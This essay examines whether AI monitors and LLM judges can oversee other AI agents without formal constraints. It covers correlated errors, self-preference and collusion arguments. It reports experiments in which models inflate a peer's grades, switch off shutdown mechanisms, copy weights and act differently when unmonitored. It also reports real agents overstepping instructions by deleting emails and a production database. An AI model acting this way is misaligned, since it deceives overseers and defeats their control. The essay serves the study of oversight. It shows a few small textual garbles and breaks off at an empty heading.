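# Should AI systems oversee other AI systems without formal constraints?

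## What does the principle say, and what counts as a formal constraint?

An overseer is a person or system that judges what another system does and can approve, block or report it. In AI oversight of AI, the overseer is itself an AI model, today usually a large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots. AI overseers increasingly judge the work of agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, for example by running code or using other software. Under one principle, nobody should trust an AI overseer on its judgment alone, and a formal constraint should limit what it does. A formal constraint is a limit precise enough that a machine can enforce or check it, or that someone can prove it holds under stated assumptions.

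### Why AI overseers exist, and what they do

The most obvious reason to have AI oversee AI is the volume of work to review. AI generates 75% of Google's new code, according to a company figure cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and engineers still have to approve it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but the company suspects that many people had stopped reading them.

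A human-in-the-loop design requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. Its best-known weakness is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an AI overseer caught it 89% of the time. The testers had no code of their own at stake.

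Speed is another reason. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people cannot easily follow agents that act faster than they do and in large numbers. Some of the agents' actions may also be impossible to undo. Expertise matters more for future systems. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Their plan, recounted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, was to build an AI system that could do the research on supervising other AI systems.

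AI overseers do three jobs. One is grading outputs during training. For example, when a customer-service chatbot in training drafts a reply about a refund, a second model might score the draft for accuracy and courtesy. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies like those that scored well. The second model is an LLM judge, an LLM that rates or approves another model's output. The supervising model can be weaker than the one it supervises. Anthropic, for instance, has had Claude look for good ways to use weak models as "teachers" for stronger ones.

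An overseer may also monitor agents at work, reviewing their actions or written reasoning and raising alarms. Claude Code's auto mode, the default for most individual subscribers since August 2026, contains a monitor that can also block actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. The system automatically allows edits inside the user's own project and a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads. Everything else goes to an LLM, which first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project) and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the monitor should block the deletion, since the user may have meant only local copies. On 10,000 real actions, the two passes together had a false-alarm rate (the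 share of harmless cases flagged as harmful) of 0.4%.

AI overseers also investigate records of what a system has already done. In Anthropic's testing toolbox Petri, an "auditor" model puts the model under test through simulated situations. LLM judges then score the transcripts and pass the most concerning ones to people. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an AI auditing agent identified three models the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two benign ones. This was an easy version of the task because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did.

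### The argument in steps

The case for the principle runs as follows.

1. Nobody can guarantee how an AI overseer will behave.
2. The overseer may make the same mistakes as the system it oversees.
3. The overseer may side with that system, or that system may persuade it.
4. A further AI overseer, added to check the first, raises the same doubts.
5. So the chain of oversight must end in something that does not rest on a model's judgment or goodwill.

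The absence of a guarantee is the least controversial part. Anthropic's monitor let through 17% of 52 real cases where Claude Code had tried to go beyond what its user wanted. The sample is small and the rate may fall, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Correlated errors are mistakes that two systems tend to make on the same cases. Suppose an agent errs on one case in ten, and its overseer is blind to errors on one case in ten. If the two tenths are unrelated, one case in a hundred ends as an undetected mistake. If they are the same tenth, every mistake escapes and the overseer has contributed nothing. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, gives the general formula:

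P(escape) = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the first system introduces a flaw in a given case, t is the chance that the checker misses it, and E is the average over all cases. The covariance, Cov, measures how far the two chances rise and fall together. In the example it is 0 when the tenths are unrelated and 0.09 when they coincide. For real pairs of models, it has to be measured.

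Collusion is cooperation between an overseer and the system it oversees, against the interests of those who set up the oversight. An agent can also persuade its overseer without colluding, by giving a convincing justification for what it is about to do. To guard against this, Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the record before the monitor reads it, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The agent can then no longer argue that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion. But if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

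The natural response is to add an overseer for the overseer, which starts a regress. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for turning instructions into checkable rules, uses the Roman poet Juvenal's old version of this worry as its epigraph, "Who will watch the watchmen?" *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) makes the regress precise by representing each evaluator by the distinctions it can draw. An evaluator must give the same verdict on any two inputs it cannot tell apart. A system that draws all of its evaluator's distinctions, and others besides, can answer as though it drew only the evaluator's, and its replies will not reveal the difference. Finding out what the evaluator misses takes another evaluator that draws finer distinctions, whose own limits are just as unknown.

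The основной problem with a chain of AI overseers is the evidence for its reliability, more than its length. Longer chains can help a good deal. Three overseers that each miss a tenth of errors, independently of one another, would together miss one in a thousand. But someone has to establish both the miss rate and the independence, and if the evidence is another model's verdict, that model's reliability has to be established too. Mahran also proves that an extra monitor improves the group only if it can tell apart some pair of cases that no existing monitor can. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, has described the same circularity in practice. AI systems capable enough to help much with safety work would also be capable of serious harm, so people would need to make them substantially trustworthy before using them for it. The alignment researchers whom Transformer asked knew of no public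 test for whether a model has reached that point.

Putting a person at the end of the chain does not automatically stop the regress. People are evaluators with limits of their own, and Mahran's analysis does not treat them as an exception. The conclusion therefore calls for a mechanism that works without any judgment. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, allow a second option, since they say that preventing failures requires either limits defined in advance or immediate human judgment about what to allow. Even a mechanical limit has a human author. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that human judgment remains an "anchor" for the whole system, and that this anchor can move from the moment of action back to the moment of design.

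The argument is compelling for someone who wants a guarantee, but an operator who can tolerate a known error rate might reasonably stop the chain at a well-tested monitor, provided that the tests resemble real use and the monitored system does not behave differently when tested.

### A strong and a weak reading

On the strong reading, the principle forbids any AI oversight without proof. On the weak reading, AI overseers may advise, raise alarms and even settle routine matters, but fixed bounds must limit their power. The principle has no single author, and the writers who come closest to either reading were mostly answering a broader question.

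The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro come closest to the strong reading. Their paper *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) calls mathematical proof the only path that guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Their main argument is that a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, so people can accept a checked proof from an AI system they do not trust at all. The research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI builds on the same idea. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to discover the algorithms and write both the code and the proofs, while people keep control of the requirements. They also expect that most of the powerful systems people finally deploy will not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. That would leave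 no place for an LLM judge that makes the final decision. Their claim is about guarantees, and it leaves open how much an unproved overseer might reduce risk in the meantime.

Ghanem defends something close to the weak reading, proposing that an accountable person set an "action envelope" in advance. An action belongs inside the envelope if the organisation could reverse it in tolerable time. The machine takes these actions at full speed, and people review them afterwards. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, or the machine cannot take them at all. People keep authority over the requirements, responsibility for the results and the power to halt the system, without having to approve every action. The trade outlet SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the same position as "one AI watches another, under human-defined constraints".

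Claude Code's auto mode follows this pattern in part. If its monitor blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a simple counter transfers the decision from both models to the user. But for actions that no fixed rule covers, the monitor's approval is final. Failure is much more serious when an overseer replaces a human approver, because it can let harm through. An overseer that can only add vetoes to fixed rules will mostly waste time or leave the rules' result unchanged when it fails.

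### Three kinds of formal constraint

An enforced limit on action is a barrier outside the model that stops certain actions whatever any model outputs. A machine-checked proof shows that a program or design meets its specification, which is a precise statement, in logic or code, of what a system must or must not do. The proof must have been accepted by a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A mathematical bound on error is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how often a mistake can get through, under stated assumptions.

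Enforced limits are the oldest of the three. Manheim and Homewood mention the automatic control of fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set limits on them in advance. In Claude Code, users can write "deny rules". According to Anthropic's documentation, the software applies these rules before the AI monitor sees the action, and they block in every mode, even the one that skips permission requests. Auto mode also has "hard denies", such as a ban on sending private code to outsiders. Despite the similar name, the monitor itself applies these, so the ban works only when the model recognises an upload as a leak. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

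In proof-carrying code, the producer of a program, which may be an untrusted AI system, supplies a machine-checkable proof that the program will satisfy the specification. Before running the program, the recipient runs a proof checker, and refuses the program if the check fails. The checker can be very short, and *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) gives a length of 300 lines of Python. People then have to trust the checker, the machine that runs it and the specification, but they don't have to trust the author of the proof.

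Mahran's paper contains a small example of a bound on error. An examiner shows someone a red card and then a green one, each time asking for a card of the same colour back. A person who cannot tell red from green returns red with some probability p whichever card the examiner shows, and green with probability at most 1 − p. The chance of passing both times is therefore at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. If the examiner shows each card m times, the chance of passing every time is at most 4^(−m), or less than one in a thousand for m = 5. Mahran proves this for any system that cannot distinguish two inputs that its evaluator can, assuming that each attempt is independent and that the evaluator tests the right pair. The test can catch a system that overstates what it can distinguish, but not one that hides an ability.

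### Why a written instruction is not a formal constraint

A written instruction to a model belongs to none of these kinds, because the model processes it as text along with everything else and nothing outside the model enforces it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but to do nothing until she agreed. It began deleting them anyway. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she describes running to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone. The same set-up had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the software seems to have lost the instruction when it compressed the larger inbox to fit the model's working memory. The article also reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University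 and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of cases.

A more damaging case followed in April, when a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all the backups in nine seconds. This led to a 30-hour outage, according to the incident record in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Afterwards the agent quoted its standing rule never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reprints. The rule covered git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but the agent deleted the data through a hosting company's interface. Software that enforced the rule to the letter would therefore have allowed the deletion, although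 the usual lesson drawn from the case is that the agent ignored its instructions. After a similar deletion in 2025, which Ghanem describes, the vendor changed what its agent could reach. It separated development data from production data, improved data recovery, and added a planning mode in which the agent cannot act.

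## Do AI overseers make the same mistakes as the systems they check?

When an AI overseer's approval is final, much depends on whether it misses the agent's mistakes, or misses the same mistakes as a second overseer.

### The cost of shared misses

Suppose that two overseers each miss 5% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25% of faults, or one in 400. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss about 2.6%, or one in 38. For two overseers with the same miss rate, the formula is:

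P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that an overseer misses a given fault, 0.05 in this example. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the two overseers' misses are related. It is 0 if a miss by one does not change the odds of a miss by the other, and 1 if both always miss the same faults. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p), and multiplying it by ρ gives the covariance in Ghanem's formula. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that both overseers miss the fault is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625. The second overseer then catches slightly less than half of what the first one misses, whereas an independent one would catch 95%.

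Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for unequal miss rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The result cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. One of the two rates can also be the rate at which an agent introduces faults, as in Ghanem's formula.

### How alike are models' errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' mistakes. It measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the 71-model leaderboard, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the 349-model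 leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement would arise between any test-takers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models with nothing obvious in common.

Kim and colleagues tested how this affects oversight by using one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. This judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as right. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

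Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Take two independent models that are each right 90% of the time. Both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. A standard correction asks how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

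If the results of these two models in fact match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine this into a measure called CAPA. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. Observed agreement is then the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is

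a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options in a question. A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among instruction-tuned models, those trained further to follow users' requests.

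Faulty answer keys could produce part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, two good models that both answer correctly will appear to share a mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports wrong answers in the key for MMLU-Pro, one of the two question sets behind the trend. But models also share errors when the key is correct. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.28 between models' errors on simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two".

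Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number, and errors in the answer key may account for some of these failures. Still, Chen proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, if three overseers each miss half of all faults, and any two of them err independently, the share of faults that all three miss could be a quarter or zero.

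The most direct evidence on panels of LLM judges comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine judges from seven model families (a family being one developer's line of models) had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority answer of 100 people served as the correct one. A formula from survey statistics converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

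effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of items, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if they had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

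Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so an "error" may be a defensible minority reading. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. People's errors are also correlated. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent votes.

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with fixed answers, and in most of them two models answer the same question. In real oversight, one model reviews what another has done. Reviewing work can be easier than doing it, which would make shared failures rarer. But Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another wrote.

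### Do LLM judges favour models like themselves?

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLM judges can favour their own answers. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked this bias to models' ability to recognise their own writing. They found that LLMs rated their own texts above those by people or other models when human annotators considered the texts equally good. All three models tested could pick out their own writing more than half the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at this, the models' self-preference strengthened or weakened in proportion.

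An AI judge may prefer its own answers because they are correct. To test for this, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers and looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge in the study, preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Such cases were uncommon because the model made few errors. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias.

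In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) dispute how much of this is self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem may pick a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. So they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the votes changed. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect. On the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 showed no excess preference for its own inferior work. But on general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B was still 19 percentage points more likely to vote for a wrong answer when the answer was its own.

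This correction changes the explanation of the oversight risk more than the risk itself. A judge that accepts wrong answers to questions it cannot solve will approve the errors of any system that fails on the same questions. Hiding which system wrote an answer would not help, because the judge and that system lack the same ability.

AI judges also favour other models that are closely related to them. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

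*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolated the family effect by comparing how different judges scored the same models' answers, with no judge scoring its own text. In all four families tested, judges gave models from their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Familiarity seems to be a large part of the reason. Text from the same family was easier for the judges to predict, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%. The order of the answers was a bigger source of error, as swapping the two answers changed the verdict in 55% of comparisons. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranking eight anonymous answers placed their own family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, though that average includes the judge's own answers.

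*User as Code* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, found the same ranking of seven systems whether a Gemini model or Claude Opus 4.7 judged the answers. This does not rule out bias in the Gemini judge, because all seven systems used Gemini to write their answers, and a judge that favoured Gemini's text could have raised every score without changing the order. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) treat it as an open question whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

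Running the monitor in a separate conversation from the agent largely avoids one bias of this kind. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions, such as changes to code. They presented each action either in a fresh conversation or as something the model had done earlier in the current one. The models tended to rate the same action more favourably in the second case, and in one test they were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and extra reasoning did not reliably help. The bias does not depend on any deliberate attempt to protect the agent. Developers can easily overlook it because they often test monitors on fixed examples from other sources, where it is weak or absent.

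### Does choosing a different developer help?

AI overseers do make the same mistakes as the systems they check, to a degree that varies widely. Some of the best evidence comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), in which 12 models from four families checked one another's solutions. Verifiers accepted wrong solutions more often when their own answers were more similar to the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a verifier of another family. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) likewise found that an auditor from the same family as the judge model corrected only a fraction of the judge's bias. Which auditor from another family worked best depended on the type of bias, such as deference to an authority or to the user's stated preference.

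The effect on error correlation is often small. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, found one of the larger differences. The last two columns below apply the formula to each correlation, assuming two overseers that each miss 5% of faults. These figures are illustrative because the correlations come from tasks with other error rates.

| Source and task | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both miss, same family | Both miss, different families |
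|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Changing model families removes between a twentieth and a third of the joint misses in this example. Even the lowest joint miss rate is about six times the 0.25% expected if the errors were independent. Diversity can still help. The *SynthAVE* panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed each of its judges. Kohli's panel, though, did no better than its best member.

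Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller benefit when they counted shared errors directly. Their figures in the table come from simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether it treats a claim as true. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse. These classifiers were wrong about a fifth of the time, so many of their errors would coincide by chance regardless of correlation. Diversity helps more when miss rates are low. At a 5% miss rate, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about a quarter of joint misses. Halving both miss rates would remove about half, so a more accurate overseer from the same family can be better.

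Shared training data probably explains much of why choosing an overseer from a different developer does so little to prevent shared mistakes. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can all learn the same common misconceptions. Similar fine-tuning methods may also make the models more alike. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These findings don't isolate the effect of training data. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

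An operator can instead choose models by how differently they behave. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's replies compressed together, since texts with shared structure take up less space when compressed jointly. After correcting the scores for length and character frequencies, they used them to select groups of five dissimilar models. On separate question sets, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups.

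Whichever models an operator picks, it is hard to count their shared errors on live work because nobody has an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that doesn't need one. Each overseer separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two overseers each accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' answers both accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. It misses the shared error when both overseers accept the false claim and reject the true one. Training overseers to be consistent could therefore leave the check with nothing to detect while many of their shared errors remain.

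## Would one AI cover up for another?

An AI overseer covers up for another model when it detects a fault and does not report it. This differs from two models missing the same fault because they learned the same misconception. Making the overseer more accurate would not prevent a cover-up. Researchers have long argued about whether advanced AI systems would cooperate in this way, and experiments in 2026 showed existing models inflating the grades of other models that faced shutdown.

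### The dispute over collusion

In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines two AI agents that can each steal one cookie a day. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. If the other agent interferes, it gains 1 point and the would-be thief loses 2. Each agent has a reason to stop the other, so one might expect no thefts.

But the agents meet every day. Suppose each lets the other steal until the other interferes, and from then on stops every theft. An agent that keeps quiet earns 1 point a day. An agent that interferes earns 2 points that day, one from its own theft and one from stopping the other's, and nothing afterwards. If a point tomorrow is worth a fraction δ of a point today, keeping quiet is at least as good when:

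1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

This holds whenever δ is at least one half. If the agents meet only once, there are no future thefts to protect, so an agent does better by interfering. Christiano notes that even then, both might steal if they could make binding promises or predict each other's reasoning well enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that superintelligent systems could cover up for one another. In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it gains by approving a design that is disastrous for people. People could not join the bargain, because they cannot reason reliably about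 a superintelligence's code. Yudkowsky concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent.

This argument assumes that each system has its own long-term goals and would rather have a share of the universe than risk getting nothing. It also assumes that the checker can verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky says rules out human-level intelligences. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* drops the need for communication. If every superintelligence knows how the others think, each can infer that the others would accept the same deal, and act as though they had agreed to it.

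Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that developers can readily prevent collusion. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) repeats an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with one another repeatedly, and much harder among many different systems that have narrow communication channels, make one-off decisions and know little about their wider situation. Drexler therefore proposes that some AI systems compete to suggest plans, others compete to find faults in them, and people choose among the plans. The models would stay fixed from one problem to the next and keep no memory of earlier cases, so they could not form the kind of relationship that protects the cookie thieves.

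A single honest critic can expose a cover-up, so adding critics can make a cover-up less likely to survive. If each of n critics would independently expose it with probability q, it survives with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.2, a cover-up survives ten critics 11% of the time and twenty critics about 1% of the time. But if the ten critics are copies of one model that always act alike, it survives 80% of the time, as it would with one critic. Drexler's case therefore depends on real diversity among the critics, which is hard to get just by switching developers. It also assumes that developers control what each system sees and reward critics for finding faults, and that people can tell a true accusation from a false one.

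Christiano gives another reason to doubt that one AI would cover up for another. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model after each example in the direction that would have improved its score on that example. An overseer that let a theft pass would have scored higher by stopping it, so training pushes it towards stopping thefts, regardless of how this affects it later. The argument works if training scores each decision separately and someone knows the right verdict. It is weaker for models that learn from the final outcome of a long task, where letting something pass early on may lead to a higher score at the end.

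Yudkowsky and Drexler are largely describing different systems. Yudkowsky is writing about superintelligent agents with their own goals, and Drexler about specialised components that developers arrange to guard against collusion. Neither describes the common arrangement today, in which one monitor watches one agent through a long session. That arrangement has few of Drexler's safeguards, although Anthropic restricts communication by hiding the agent's prose from its monitor.

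### Protection without a bargain

Potter and colleagues (2026) found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that models may protect another model even when nobody has offered them anything. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Both sides of this dispute, by contrast, treat collusion as an exchange in which each system gets something.

In each of six scenarios, the model works for a fictional company called OpenBrain on a task that involves another AI agent, its "peer". If the model does the task faithfully, the peer faces shutdown or the deletion of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The model has no instructions to prevent this. In the main version, the model learns about the peer from a memory file, which records 47 rounds of trust games between them. The file gives the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, depending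 on whether their history was good, neutral or bad.

| Scenario | Faithful behaviour | Behaviour counted as protection |
|---|---|---|
| Financial report | Give the loss-making peer a C, which triggers shutdown | Giving a higher grade |
| Marking the peer's answers | Report a score below the pass mark | Reporting a passing score |
| Marking, with access to the shutdown settings | Leave shutdown switched on | Switching it off |
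| Marking, with and without announced monitoring | Shut down the failing peer in both cases | Shutting it down less often when unmonitored |
| Moving files between servers | Leave old files behind, including the peer's weights | Copying the weights across |
| Clearing a server | Delete the files, including the peer's weights | Copying the weights to another server |

All eight models protected the peer in some way, even when it had a bad history. They protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99%, though rates varied greatly between models and scenarios. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that the highest rate came from Gemini 3 Flash, which switched off the shutdown mechanism for a cooperative peer in nearly every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and asking for an appeals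 process. An open refusal is inconvenient, but the operator can at least see that the task is unfinished, which an inflated grade would hide.

To separate protection from ordinary generosity, the researchers compared grades with and without a shutdown policy:

protective inflation = share of grades inflated when failure means shutdown − share inflated when no policy mentions shutdown

For example, if a model inflated 40% of grades under the policy and 10% without it, the difference would be 30 percentage points. Subtracting removes leniency and marking mistakes unrelated to what happens to the peer, including most correlated errors.

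It also shows why inflated grades are a problem for oversight. An operator who tests an LLM judge on old examples, where nothing is at stake, would measure only the 10%. The judge would be least reliable when its verdict determines whether a faulty system stays in use. Announced spot checks could also mislead, because some models followed the shutdown rule more often when told the company was watching. Dawn Song, who led the research, suspects that such behaviour may already be distorting the scores AI models give one another, according to a Wired story reprinted in AI News' *AI Models Lie, Cheat, and Steal to Protect Other Models* (2026).

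The presence of a peer also affected how models treated their own shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang, 2026) compared four models when they evaluated themselves alone, themselves with a peer in the scenario, or a peer. With a peer present, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Potter and colleagues had found the same tendency. Yang's results depended heavily on the model, though. Some models overrode the instructions, some refused on ethical grounds and some complied fully.

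### What happened when others repeated the experiments

A separate team repeated the experiments in 2026 with five of the eight models, using 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer history. It tested only the behaviours that had statistically significant results in the original study. In most scenarios, the models again protected peers with better histories more. The size of the effect matched the original less consistently. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

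When the original researchers re-ran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged set-up, they too got different results from the ones they had published. The replicators suspect that Google changed something behind the model's public interface. If so, an operator who measures an overseer's bias once cannot assume that the figure will still hold a few months later.

The replicators then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection for the human and for the AI did not differly significantly. Samples of this size could have missed a modest difference, but the result counts against the idea that models are especially loyal to other AI systems. The models may avoid verdicts that would harm anyone, human or AI, which would still be a bias for an operator who needs accurate grades.

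Other extensions tested whether model size, reasoning and training affect the behaviour. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected peers less, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model tested after three successive stages of training, the combined rate of the four kinds of protection barely changed (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%). But copying of weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while differences between monitored and unmonitored behaviour rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who tracked only the copying would have thought that training had removed most of the problem.

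### Objections to the experiments

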